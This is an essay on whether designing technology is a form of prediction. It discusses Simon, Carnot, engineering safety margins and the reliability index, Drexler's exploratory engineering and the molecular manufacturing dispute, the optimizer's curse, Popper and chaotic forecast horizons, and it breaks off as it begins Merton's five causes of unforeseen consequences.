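# Designing technology as a form of prediction, and why the effects of new technology are hard to foresee

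## The claim that designing is a kind of prediction

Designing something means deciding what it will be before it exists. An engineer sets the span and thickness of a bridge before anyone pours concrete, and a programmer decides how the parts of a program will exchange data before anyone writes the code. Each decision rests on a belief about what the finished thing will do. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala concludes that designing technology is a special case of prediction. His example is the designer of a steam engine, who has to predict how steam behaves under different conditions and whether a candidate engine will turn steam pressure into useful work. Sotala is discussing AI, but the point applies equally to human engineers.

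If Sotala is right, designers can make wrong predictions, just as weather forecasters can, so it makes sense to ask how often they do and what they get wrong.

In its simplest form the claim describes a choice. The designer has a goal, G, and a set of candidate designs, D. For each candidate d the designer estimates how probable it is that the goal will come about if somebody builds d, and picks the candidate with the highest estimate:

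choose the d in D with the highest P(G | somebody builds d)

For a steam engine, G might be "keeps this mine dry on a ton of coal a day", and D might contain a few dozen combinations of cylinder, boiler and condenser. Real goals can be met to different degrees and at different costs, so a fuller version would replace the probability with an expected value, but the simple version is enough to show what kind of prediction a designer needs.

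### Conditional prediction

A probability of this sort is a conditional prediction about what will happen if somebody builds a certain thing, and it leaves open whether anybody will. The philosopher of science Karl Popper thought the difference between this and ordinary prophecy very important. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* explains that he approved of predictions of the form "if you want A, do B", which anyone can test by doing B and looking for A, but condemned the unconditional "A will happen" of the historicists, who believed they could foretell the course of history. An engineer's claim about an engine is of the first kind.

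This spares the designer a great deal. Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism*, held that no rational or scientific method can predict how knowledge will grow. Anyone who had to say in 1769 which engines other people would invent by 1850, and when, would have run straight into that difficulty. James Watt, improving the steam engine in that year, did not have to say. He needed to know what iron, water and steam would do in a particular arrangement, and those facts did not depend on what his rivals were thinking. (Exploratory engineering, Eric Drexler's term for analysing designs that known physics allows but that nobody can yet manufacture, relies on the same independence.)

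Conditional predictions can also be inaccurate without changing the designer's choice, which depends only on how the candidates rank. A designer who overrates every candidate's chance of success by ten percentage points will still choose the same one. But the estimate for the chosen design tends to be too high, even when the designer's estimates are unbiased overall. Suppose ten designs each have a true 60 per cent chance of success, and the designer's unbiased estimates scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of ten points. The highest estimate will average about 75 per cent, because choosing the highest favours designs whose chances were overestimated.

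Experience does not correct every mistake designers make. The chosen design is built, which shows whether it works, but the rejected ones are not, so an engineer who rejected a sound design may never find out. Any record of how well designers predict therefore mostly covers the designs they expected to work.

### Two replies, and Simon's account of design

One reply to Sotala is that a good designer must be fairly good at prediction, but that this is not enough. Someone with a black box that simulated physics perfectly could describe any machine to it and learn exactly what that machine would do. But they would still have to think of the machine themselves, and they would not learn why one machine works and another fails, beyond the fact that the physics comes out that way.

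The trouble lies in D, the set of candidates, which the formula takes as given but somebody has to fill. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI research, gives an example in *The Sciences of the Artificial* (1996; first published in 1969). "Means for scratching diamonds" states an objective, but nobody has a design until they have found at least one material that is hard enough. Simon remarks that "designing would be synonymous with wishing" if engineers could always produce an inner structure to suit the task.

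The owner of the black box, a perfect simulator, can design by crude search if the candidates are few or if small improvements lead step by step to large ones. But a machine with only twenty features to settle and ten options for each has 10^20 possible designs, and checking them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Sotala might answer that choosing which candidates to check is itself a prediction about where the good designs lie. This answer has some merit, but it stretches the word "prediction" a long way. When someone first thinks of condensing steam outside the cylinder, for example, calling that idea a forecast adds little.

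The other reply is that designers can often use trial and error instead of predicting in advance. Simon's example is the early development of time-sharing systems, which let many people use one computer at once. The engineers had only fragments of theory for predicting how a system would behave under the varied demands of real users. Most of the designs had serious deficiencies at first, and most predictions of performance were "startlingly inaccurate". The engineers made progress mainly by building the systems, watching them and improving them.

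Sotala's own example, the steam engine, gives this reply some support. In *Reflections on the Motive Power of Fire*, Sadi Carnot complained that engineers understood very little of the engine's theory and that attempts to improve it were "still directed almost by chance". Yet he thought the engines of his day differed from the first apparatus almost as much as a modern ship differs from the first raft. Yoshida's history of thermal science dates Watt's work to 1769 and Carnot's book to 1824, so engineers improved the engine for more than half a century after Watt before the general theory arrived.

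The early builders of steam engines could predict some things without a general theory of heat. Older engines cooled the whole cylinder with cold water at every stroke, then used fresh steam to reheat it. Watt moved the steam to a separate condenser so that the cylinder could stay hot. Joseph Black, a chemist Watt knew, had by then measured how much heat water absorbs when it turns to steam, and people still dispute how much the invention owed to him. Whatever Watt owed to Black, someone who can estimate how much steam a cold cylinder wastes can predict that a hot one will save fuel.

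Simon's general account of design allows for both replies. He treats designing as a cycle in which the designer generates alternatives and then tests them against the requirements. The black box does only the testing. Trial and error keeps the whole cycle, but the engineer tests an alternative by building it instead of calculating what it would do. Many kinds of test fall between pure calculation and building the finished product, and several are older than the computer. Simon mentions the wind tunnel and the model basin, in which engineers study large systems using small copies.

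Designers can rely more on building something and watching what happens when failures do little harm and show up quickly. A slow time-sharing system annoyed its users for a few weeks. A dam failure can drown people, and a material that poisons its users after twenty years gives no useful warning during a trial. Even the most patient tinkerer assumes that the next copy will behave like the one on the bench, and will keep doing so when other people use it, which is itself a prediction. Somebody therefore has to predict whatever the tests do not cover, although not every designer has to work everything out in advance.

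Even so, designing may involve less prediction than the claim suggests. Simon points out that people seldom want to predict everything about a thing and usually care about only a few of its properties. Programmers, for example, have often written chess programs that play far better than they do. They predicted that the program would win, but they could not have predicted its moves, or they would have been equally strong players themselves.

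### Function, use and wider effects

Simon describes an artifact as a meeting point between an inner environment, meaning its own substance and organisation, and an outer environment, meaning the surroundings it operates in. Whether it works depends on both. A sundial is more useful in Phoenix than in Boston, and useless in the Arctic winter. A clock for finding longitude at sea had to keep accurate time on a rolling ship, which required delicate properties that a household clock doesn't need.

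The formula can show this if e stands for the surroundings:

P(G | d) = the sum, over every possible e, of P(e | d) × P(G | d, e)

A designer needs to know what a technology will do in each kind of surroundings and how likely each kind is. When designing a roof to bear snow, the designer can take the odds from weather records, because the roof has no influence on the snowfall. But when the surroundings include people, those people may change what they do because the technology exists. The odds then depend on the design, and the designer can't get them from records made before it was built.

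It helps to distinguish between predicting a technology's function, its use and its wider effects. Function is what the built thing itself does, such as carrying a load or pumping water. Use is what people do with it, including how they change their behaviour because of it. Wider effects are the consequences for third parties, markets and institutions once many people use it. A designer needs different knowledge to predict each one, as the steam engine shows.

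A steam engine's function is a matter of physics, and Carnot set out to make it fully predictable. Machines driven by falling water or muscle already had what he called a complete theory, under which "all cases are foreseen", and he wanted the same for heat engines. He observed that an engine needs cold as well as heat, since it yields work only as heat passes from a hot body (the furnace) to a cooler one (the condenser). The process can also run backwards, with the engine consuming work to carry heat from the cold body to the hot one. If another engine drew more work from the same heat between the same two temperatures, part of its output could run the first engine backwards and put all the heat back where it came from. The rest would be work obtained from nothing, which is impossible, so no engine can do better than a perfectly reversible one.

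Norton (2022), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, credits Carnot's book with founding that science. In its modern form, Carnot's limit on the share of heat that an engine can turn into work is 1 − T(cold)/T(hot), with temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 150 °C and releases it at 40 °C can convert at most about 26 per cent, whatever its shape and whether it runs on steam, air or alcohol. A designer who knows this can reject any design that would have to exceed the limit, without building it. Carnot worked out that there was a limit while believing that heat was a fluid that passes through the engine undiminished. Later physicists rejected the fluid theory but kept the limit, so a designer can evidently get a sound prediction from a partly false theory.

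Watt could not have learned from any of this who would want an engine. For that he needed to know how deep the mines were, what coal cost at the pithead and what owners were paying for horses. Carnot gives reasons of this sort when he says that steam is cheaper than animals and, unlike wind or falling water, available at all times and places. Use is harder to predict when people can choose how to behave, because the properties of the technology don't determine what they will choose. Carnot thought the danger of putting steam engines on ships was greatly exaggerated, and more than compensated by the power to keep to a known route and resist winds that would drive a ship ashore. That is true if a captain goes on sailing as he did before, but he might equally use the new power to put to sea in weather that would once have kept him in harbour, which would reduce the gain in safety.

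Carnot was less precise about the steam engine's wider effects. He reported that coal mining in England had grown perhaps tenfold since the invention of the engine, which drained pits that had been close to abandonment. The coal replaced scarce wood in ironmaking, and the iron went into more machines. He judged that losing its steam engines would hurt England more than losing its navy. These were mostly observations, since engines had been pumping English mines for over a century when he wrote. He expected steam to become a universal motor and to create entirely new arts, over a range whose extent "can scarcely be predicted". He was right about the spread of steam, though petrol engines and electric motors eventually took over most of the jobs he had in mind for it. Neither Watt nor Carnot could have calculated how burning coal around the world would affect the climate. Svante Arrhenius,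 a Swedish chemist, published the first real estimate of the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896.

Other people's inventions, which the designer could safely ignore while working on the engine's function, matter to its wider effects. The engine changed the world largely through railways, steamships and factories that others devised around it. Anyone predicting those effects in 1769 would have had to predict these inventions too, which Popper thought impossible.

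The evidence on how well people make these predictions is also uneven. Predictions about function are the easiest to test. In a blind prediction, engineers commit to an answer before they see the measured result, which rules out hindsight, but the test usually takes place under laboratory conditions. Investigations of failures show what designers overlooked in things that people trusted, but they can't show how often designers are wrong, because designs that work aren't investigated. Field data show what people do with a product. Randomised trials, which give a tool to some people and withhold it from others by lot, can separate the effect of the tool from the kind of person who chooses it, though usually over months rather than decades. The evidence on wider effects is mostly limited to old forecasts that can be compared with what happened, and studies of whether particular methods help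 people anticipate harm before release. Many of those forecasts are vague, and few are conditional. AI systems make prediction more complicated, because developers choose how to train a model but then have to find out what it does, and because these systems now produce designs of their own.

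## Arguments that designers can make outcomes predictable

Engineers can partly choose what they will have to predict, while weather forecasters have to predict whatever the atmosphere does. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, rests much of his case for designers' foresight on this difference. In passages of *Radical Abundance* (2013) that Farnam Street reproduces, he observes that the weather, the folding of membrane proteins and the formation of crystals are all hard to predict, and that all result from spontaneous processes. Nobody arranged for such processes to be easy to calculate, but an engineer who can't calculate how a part will behave can often use a different one.

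In 2006 chemists still could not reliably predict a natural protein's fold from its sequence, but Drexler (2006) reported in *Engines of Creation 2.0* that designing and making a new protein now took weeks. Design is easier than prediction in one respect, because the designer needs only one sequence that folds as intended and can avoid any whose folding is doubtful.

Drexler adds that extra possibilities help engineers, though they would trouble scientists. Biologists with three rival accounts of an animal's ancestry know that at least two are wrong, but car makers with three workable suspension designs can use any of them. A fourth design makes it more likely that one will be excellent.

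Sometimes a designer can remove the need for a prediction. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) describes several ways engineers do this. If they replace a flammable material with a fireproof one, they no longer have to estimate how often it will catch fire. If they fit a boiler with a safety valve, which lets out steam when the pressure gets too high, they don't need to know how carelessly somebody will stoke it.

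Isolating parts from one another also reduces what the designer must work out. A machine with 100 parts has 4,950 pairs of parts that might affect each other. If the designer groups the parts into ten modules of ten, and lets each module affect the others only through a fixed connection, there are 450 pairs of parts within the modules and 45 pairs of modules to consider, a tenth of the original number. This reduction depends on the modules staying isolated, which the designer must also predict, because heat, vibration and the effects of a failing power supply can pass between them.

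Backup systems also depend on failures being independent. If two safety barriers each fail once in 100 emergencies, independently of each other, both will fail once in 10,000. But if one emergency in 1,000 disables both at once, they will fail together about ten times as often. Hansson's example is the *Titanic*, whose hull had sixteen watertight compartments, four of which could flood without danger. Because people believed the ship could not sink, it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. He argues that a good engineer should keep the lifeboats even when a calculation indicates that they aren't worth their cost, because the calculation may be wrong.

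### Safety margins and the reliability index

A safety margin is capacity beyond the predicted need, which a designer adds because the prediction may be wrong. Engineers often express it as a ratio called the safety factor. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can bear twice the greatest load its designers expect. Drexler points out that a scientist whose predictions are off by 10 per cent will want to know why, while an engineer can "add a 50 percent margin of safety, and move on."

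How much protection a margin gives depends on how uncertain the strength and the load are. Structural engineers measure this with the reliability index, β:

β = (mean strength − mean load) / √(strength variance + load variance)

The numerator is the average gap between strength and load, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that gap, since the variances of independent quantities add. As Duke University's *Limit State, Reliability Index, and Safety Factors* (2026) explains, β is therefore the number of standard deviations between the average case and failure. If strength and load are both normally distributed, the probability of failure is Φ(−β), the share of a normal distribution that lies more than β standard deviations below its mean.

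Suppose a steel rod has a mean strength of 150 kilonewtons, with a standard deviation of 15, and carries a mean load of 100, with a standard deviation of 20. Its strength exceeds the load by 50 on average, and the standard deviation of that difference is √(225 + 400) = 25. β is therefore 50/25 = 2, and the rod has about a 2.3 per cent chance of breaking. The table compares this rod with three alternatives.

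| Design | Mean strength | Standard deviation of strength | Standard deviation of load | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rod | 150 | 15 | 20 | 2 | 2.3% |
| Stronger rod | 200 | 15 | 20 | 4 | 0.003% |
| Stronger rod, strength varies more | 200 | 20 | 20 | 3.5 | 0.02% |
| Original rod, both uncertainties halved | 150 | 7.5 | 10 | 4 | 0.003% |

Making the rod a third stronger cuts the chance of failure about 700-fold, if its strength doesn't also become more variable. Halving both uncertainties would have the same effect, but it might take years of research, and some of the uncertainty is real variation that no research can remove. This is a strong argument that designers can make outcomes predictable, because a designer who can afford more steel can rely on a mediocre prediction.

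Steel costs money, however, so engineers limit how much they use. GeoPrac's *LRFD for Geotech* (2007) gives a usual target reliability index (β) of 2.3 to 3.5 for a bridge's substructure, which corresponds to a failure probability of about 1 to 0.02 per cent. The Duke notes suggest choosing the β that minimises the cost of construction plus the cost of failure times its probability. In their worked example, that β is 2.7.

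These percentages are reliable only if the assumptions behind them hold. The simple formula requires strength and load to be independent, which isn't true of a timber roof that weakens in the same wet winters that bring heavy snow. The designer also has to know the means and standard deviations, and the conversion from β to a probability depends on the shape of the distribution in its tails, where engineers have the least data. JCSS's *Annex C*, part of a model code for structural reliability, warns that results can be very sensitive to the choice of distribution. If the gap between strength and load followed a distribution with heavier tails (Student's t with five degrees of freedom, scaled to the same standard deviation), the chance of failure at β = 4 would be about 0.18 per cent, more than fifty times the figure in the table.

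The formula also leaves out any kind of failure that nobody modelled. The calculation above covers only a rod that breaks when pulled too hard. Suppose the rod also has a 0.1 per cent chance of failing through corrosion of a kind the designer never considered. Raising β from 2 to 4 would cut the total risk from about 2.4 per cent to about 0.1 per cent, but raising it further would achieve almost nothing. Tests don't always reveal the missing kind of failure either. Misleading test results led the makers of the Comet airliner to misjudge its resistance to metal fatigue.

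Thoft-Christensen (2008), in *System Reliability*, states that human errors in design, construction, maintenance or use cause most structural failures. His methods leave out such errors, and he accepts that the probabilities they give are much smaller than those observed in practice. An engineer who quotes a failure probability of 0.003 per cent has therefore usually estimated only the risk from unlucky combinations of load and strength, and the total risk of collapse is considerably higher.

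Safety factors may protect against some failures that designers don't foresee. According to Hansson, engineers intend them to cover imperfect theories, unknown mechanisms and human error as well as variable loads and materials. A thicker rod, for example, will usually survive unexpected corrosion for longer. But thicker steel plate is more prone to brittle fracture, so adding metal can guard against one kind of failure while making another more likely. Designers therefore need to know something about a danger to tell what kind of margin will protect against it.

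### Exploratory engineering

Drexler extends the argument to machines that nobody can yet make. He accepts, as Popper did, that nobody can predict what scientists will discover, but he thinks that some of what future engineers will be able to do follows from known physics. Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* describes the results of this kind of reasoning, called exploratory engineering, as lower bounds on the capabilities of future technology.

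To establish a lower bound on what technology can do, an analyst describes one machine that would do a certain job, relying only on well-tested physical laws, and shows that it would work even if the estimates were considerably off. Engineers may later find a better machine, but the first will remain possible unless the laws it relies on turn out to be wrong under the conditions in which it operates. An upper bound would be much harder to establish, since the analyst would have to rule out every better machine that anyone might invent.

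The method works only where the physics is mature. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an account of the same approach under another name, excludes wormholes because the theory behind them is too new. It also excludes dramatic improvements in weather forecasting, which would require scientific discoveries as well as engineering.

Drexler's favourite example of successful prediction is the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher who studied space travel. According to a review of *Radical Abundance* on Fourmilab, Tsiolkovsky had shown by 1903 that a rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit without breaking any physical law, and that known materials would suffice. He had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance system.

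The central calculation is short. A rocket that starts with mass M, burns its propellant and ends with mass m gains a speed of

v = u ln(M/m)

where u is the speed of its exhaust. Reaching a low orbit takes about 9.4 kilometres per second, including what the rocket loses to gravity and air resistance. With gunpowder, whose exhaust leaves at around 2 kilometres per second, M/m would have to be about 110, so that more than 99 per cent of the rocket would be propellant. Hydrogen and oxygen give about 4.4 kilometres per second, which brings M/m down to 8.5 and the propellant to 88 per cent. A rocket in two stages that drops its empty first stage halfway can do better still. Propellant then needs to make up only about two thirds of the starting mass at each stage, counting everything the stage has to lift. (Tsiolkovsky published a detailed study of such "rocket trains" in 1929.)

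None of this required Tsiolkovsky to foresee any new science, and he was right. Sputnik reached orbit in 1957 on a rocket that burned kerosene instead of hydrogen, which fits Drexler's account well, because a lower bound on what engineers can achieve doesn't specify how they will achieve it. But nobody could have used Tsiolkovsky's equation to predict that reaching orbit would take 54 years, or that two governments building missiles would pay for most of the work. Drexler also picked this example when everybody already knew that rockets worked. It shows that exploratory engineering can succeed, but not how often. To estimate that, somebody would have to collect the analyses that failed as well.

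### The dispute over molecular manufacturing

Drexler believes that the same method shows that molecular manufacturing is feasible. In molecular manufacturing, machines would build products by bringing reactive molecules together at exact positions. He introduced the idea to a wide public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and analysed it in detail in *Nanosystems* (1992). According to his 2006 account, the tiny self-replicating "assemblers" in the first book proved needlessly complicated, and the second book instead proposed factories about the size of a desktop.

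Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes. Smalley argued in 2001 that a machine that placed atoms one by one would need many fingers to control all the atoms around the point of reaction. The fingers would be too fat to fit, and the atoms would stick to them. The two men then exchanged four letters, which appear in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* with an introduction by Baum (2003).

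Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes build molecules without gripping each atom, and his machines would position whole reactive molecules, whose atoms would stay bonded to their neighbours. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel, or most other materials of modern technology. Drexler responded that his factories would use conveyors and positioning devices instead of enzymes, and that these would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were meant to react.

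Smalley's water argument was weak. Industry already makes semiconductors without water, by depositing vapours on a surface. In a letter reprinted in the Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler later claimed that no scientist had been willing to endorse the argument.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. If a robot arm pushes two molecules together, he wrote, they will react, but usually not in the way the designer wants, because a reaction depends on the movement of many atoms at once. Drexler had said that a designer who gets the wrong product can change the conditions or aim for a different product. Smalley thought the reactions that would work reliably might make up "a very, very short list."

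The case for designers' foresight relies on having other options when one fails. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey sympathetic to Drexler, argues that there are many ways to make stiff hydrocarbons, and that if all of them failed, designers could still try the rest of the periodic table. This is a fair reason for optimism, but having many untried routes does not guarantee that one works, and a factory needs a set of reactions that work together with very few errors. Drexler's lower bound is also less secure than Tsiolkovsky's, because Drexler had to rely mostly on calculation for the individual reactions, while Tsiolkovsky could start from the measured energy of burning hydrogen and the measured strength of metals.

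A committee of the US National Research Council examined the question in a 2006 report, which Drexler welcomed as the first competent review of his work. He quoted its finding that properties such as error rates and speed of operation can be calculated in theory but not predicted with confidence. The longer extract in *K. Eric Drexler* (2018), a biographical article, is less encouraging than his summary. The committee also found that nobody could reliably predict the best research path to such systems, and it recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations. It did not endorse Smalley's claim that such systems were impossible, or accept that Drexler's calculations had settled the matter.

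Nobody has built a molecular factory since, but this does little to refute Drexler, because a lower bound on what is possible doesn't specify when anyone will achieve it. Without a date, the claim is safer but less useful. Someone could confirm it by building the factory or refute it by finding a physical obstacle, but the passage of time alone will never decisively refute it.

The economist Robin Hanson accepts Drexler's physics but disputes the conclusions he draws from it. In Overcoming Bias' *My Critique Of Drexler*, he calls Drexler one of his heroes and expects little in *Nanosystems* to be very wrong. But he says the only argument he finds for the technology arriving suddenly is that a finished molecular factory would work quickly. He replies, in effect, that jet aircraft can circle the world in a day or two, but this never meant that the first country to industrialise could conquer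 everyone else. He guesses that in the 27 years since *Engines of Creation*, researchers had come 10 to 30 per cent of the way to the technology, without noticeable acceleration, which would leave one to three centuries to go. He also doubts that people would feel they had enough and lose much of their reason to compete, as Drexler expects, because people generally keep wanting more as they grow richer.

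In the 2006 letter, Drexler explained why he expected rapid progress. Over fifty years, he wrote, DNA technology and microelectronics had improved by factors of more than a billion, while cars and houses had changed only moderately, and molecular manufacturing belonged with the fast group. This somewhat weakens Hanson's assumption of steady progress, but it doesn't show that molecular manufacturing would arrive suddenly, because computer chips took decades of gradual and expensive improvement. A commenter on Hanson's post suggested that advanced machine intelligence could speed up the work. That may well be true, but anyone relying on it has to predict progress in machine intelligence in order to estimate when molecular manufacturing will arrive.

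Hanson's objections barely weaken Drexler's account of function. Where they succeed, it is against Drexler's predictions about timing, markets and human wants, which he could not derive from physical law.

### The optimizer's curse

The freedom to choose among designs also has a drawback, because the design with the highest estimate tends to be overrated, as in the earlier example of ten designs with equal chances of success. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the optimizer's curse.

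*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof of the curse. P is the design with the highest estimated value, which the designer picks, and B is the design that is truly best. The disappointment is P's estimate minus P's true value. P's estimate is at least as high as B's, and P's true value is no higher than B's, so the disappointment is at least B's estimate minus B's true value. That difference averages zero if the estimates are unbiased. The average disappointment is therefore at least zero, and it is greater than zero whenever errors can lead the designer to pick the wrong design.

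Smith and Winkler calculated how much the highest estimate overstates a design's value when the designs are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The average overestimate is 0.85 with three designs, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten. Drexler is right that a fourth suspension design improves a car maker's chances of having an excellent one, but it also makes the estimate for the design that looks best less trustworthy.

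Equally good designs are the worst case, because the designer's ranking then reflects only error. If the three designs have true values one standard deviation apart, the designer picks the best of them 73 per cent of the time, and the average overestimate falls. *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) corrects a mistake in their simulation, raising the average overestimate for this case from 0.22 to 0.54.

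The curse is also weaker when the candidate designs share errors. If every calculation uses the same doubtful estimate of the strength of steel, an error in that estimate raises or lowers the predictions for all the candidates together and favors none of them. The designer may then avoid the curse but still be badly wrong about the whole set.

In the steel rod example, the curse makes a poor margin look adequate. Suppose a designer has ten kinds of rod, all with a true mean strength of 150, and estimates each mean with an error whose standard deviation is 10. The rod that looks strongest will appear to have a mean of about 165. With the same load and variability as before, its reliability index will seem to be about 2.6 and its chance of failure just under 0.5 per cent. The true chance is still 2.3 per cent, about five times as high.

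Smith and Winkler's remedy is to stop taking the estimates at face value. The designer begins with a prior, meaning a distribution of how good designs of this kind tend to be, and uses Bayes' rule to combine it with the new estimate. If the prior and the errors are both normal, the corrected value is

corrected value = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior mean

where α = prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

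If an estimate is precise, α is close to 1 and the correction is small. A very uncertain estimate has an α close to 0, so its corrected value is near the average for designs of that kind. Suppose the merits of such designs average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. A familiar design has an estimated merit of 110 with a standard error of 5, while a novel one has an estimate of 120 with a standard error of 20. For the familiar design, α is 0.8 and the corrected value is 108. For the novel design, α is 0.2 and the corrected value is 104, so the familiar design is the better choice even though its original estimate was lower.

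If both estimates had been equally uncertain and the designer had used the same prior for both, the correction would have lowered the winner's expected merit, but the same candidate would still have won. The curse is therefore no reason to pick the second-best candidate or to pick at random. The corrected value is the average true merit of designs with such estimates, but only if the prior is right. In that case, a designer who chooses the highest corrected value will no longer expect disappointment.

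Ben-Haim objects to the remedy by asking "where do you get these pdf's?", meaning the probability distributions. Part of the answer is that a designer with many candidates can use their estimates to work out how much their true merits vary. If the estimates have a variance of 125, and errors are known to account for 100 of it, then the true merits have a variance of about 25. That makes α equal to 0.2, so the apparent winner should lose about four fifths of its lead over the average. Statisticians call this a hierarchical analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler's paper used one, as did a paper the blogger published a year later.

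A builder of motorway bridges can get a good prior this way, or from the records of earlier bridges. Unfamiliar designs have few precedents, so the correction is least dependable for them, even though their estimates need it most. The designer of the first molecular factory, for example, would have no earlier ones to consult, and it is unclear which other inventions count as similar.

Ben-Haim offers an alternative that needs no prior. The designer decides how much merit is enough, then picks the design whose estimate could be most wrong, relative to its uncertainty, without the result falling short. If the required merit is 90, the familiar design is clearly the better choice, because its margin of 20 points is four times its standard error, while the novel design's margin of 30 points is only one and a half times its standard error. If the required merit is 115, the familiar design's estimate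 already falls short, and the designer has to rely on the novel one, with a margin of a quarter of its standard error.

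## Arguments that the effects of technology cannot be foreseen

Safety margins and corrected estimates help designers who know roughly what could go wrong. Several writers have argued that the makers of new technology often don't know this, and a few that they never could. Most of these arguments are partly true, but they rule out less foresight than people tend to think.

### Popper on future knowledge

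In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper reduced his case against forecasting history to a few steps. The main ones are:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's main target was Marxism. A writer in Mises Wire, an online publication of the Mises Institute, mentions the objection that Marx only described tendencies and did not claim they were inevitable. If so, Popper chose the wrong target, but his argument could still be sound.

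Popper's second premise needs the most defence. Anyone who predicts the content of a discovery has to say what it is, and in doing so makes the discovery. In *After Virtue* (1981), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre imagines someone in the Stone Age who predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. When a companion asks what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe one, and so invents it.

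This supports the premise only for the content of discoveries. A drug company with a hundred compounds in early trials can reasonably expect about ten to reach the market, without knowing which. The conclusion also goes further than the premises allow, because knowledge can strongly influence history as a whole and still have little effect on parts of it. Everybody who will be 60 in 2060 is already alive, so demographers can estimate how many there will be, although a medical breakthrough could raise the number.

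The main question for a designer is whether a prediction depends on something nobody has discovered yet. Whether a steel beam will carry ten tonnes in 2040, for example, does not depend on what physicists learn in 2035. The effects of refrigerators were harder to predict. In 1928 the chemist Thomas Midgley and his colleagues at General Motors proposed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as refrigerants, because they didn't burn and were far less poisonous than the ammonia and sulphur dioxide then in use. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorine from these gases destroys ozone in the stratosphere.

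Midgley's gases would have damaged ozone regardless of what other people later invented. But to predict the damage in 1928, he would have needed chemistry that nobody knew. Popper's argument therefore applies to predictions about a fully specified design when they need knowledge that nobody has.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a *UCLA Law Review* article, points out that even a new technology has many of its effects, including harmful ones, through flows of energy and material that scientists already understand, such as exhaust gases and waste. According to the article, an unfamiliar mechanism of harm is likely to cause more difficulty and delay than an unfamiliar technology. Examples include smog from car exhaust, acid rain, the build-up of fat-soluble chemicals in animals, and the harm from CFCs. In each case, scientists identified the mechanism when the products were already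 in wide use. Such cases make up nearly all the most difficult environmental disputes of the past half century.

### Errors that grow with time

Knowing the relevant laws is not always enough. In 1961 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a computer simulation of the weather from a printout that gave three decimal places instead of six. The new run soon looked nothing like the old one. The general argument is short:

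1. In some systems, small differences in the starting conditions grow exponentially.
2. Nobody can measure the starting conditions exactly.
3. Therefore nobody can forecast such a system in detail beyond a certain time, however well they know its laws.

The premises are true and the conclusion follows. The time in question, called the forecast horizon, is easy to calculate. If errors grow at a rate λ, an initial error e becomes e × exp(λt) after time t. Setting this equal to the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate, and solving for t, gives

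T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error)

Suppose errors double every two days, which makes λ about 0.35 per day. A forecaster whose initial error is a thousandth of the tolerable one can see about 20 days ahead. Measuring 1,000 times more precisely adds only about another 20 days. The real atmosphere is less forgiving still, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each improvement in measurement gains less time than the one before. (The formula applies to any forecaster, however intelligent, so it also comes up in debates about superintelligent AI.)

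For most engineered objects, small prediction errors don't grow the way they do in weather forecasts. If an engineer underestimates the load on a bridge by 1 per cent, the bridge will sag about 1 per cent more than predicted, and the discrepancy won't double every two days. In a car with good shock absorbers, disturbances shrink, so λ is negative and small errors don't limit how far ahead the car's response can be predicted.

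The air swirling past a wing is chaotic, like the weather, but the wing's designer mainly needs the average lift, which can be steady even though nobody can forecast each eddy. The balls in a lottery machine also move chaotically, and the machine's designer relies on nobody being able to predict the draw. How fast errors grow also matters. The orbits of the inner planets are chaotic, but errors in predicting them take about five million years to grow by a factor of 2.7, so chaos makes no practical difference to somebody planning a flight to Mars.

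Designers can also deal with growing errors by correcting them early. Some fighter aircraft are unstable, which makes them more agile, but no pilot could react quickly enough to hold them steady unaided. Suppose a disturbance to such an aircraft doubles every 0.15 seconds. Uncorrected, it would grow by a factor of about 10^20 in ten seconds, though the aircraft would break up long before then. If a computer measures and corrects the motion 40 times a second, the disturbance grows by only about 12 per cent between corrections. The designer then has to predict how the aircraft will respond over a fortieth of a second, which is much easier than predicting its path over a whole flight.

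The argument applies less clearly to what people do with a technology. When people copy one another, early accidents can decide which product succeeds. The sociologists Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some saw only the songs. The rest joined one of eight separate groups and could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song. The same song could do well in one group and badly in another, although the songs that people liked best when choosing independently rarely did very badly. Something similar may happen when technologies compete. But nobody has reliably measured λ for a market, so we can't use the formula to calculate how far ahead anyone could forecast a market.

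### Merton's five causes

The sociologist Robert Merton's *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action* (1936) discusses five reasons people fail to foresee the results of their actions, including results they could have foreseen. These are ignorance, error, the pull of immediate interests, basic values, and predictions that change what they predict. Technology provides examples of all five.

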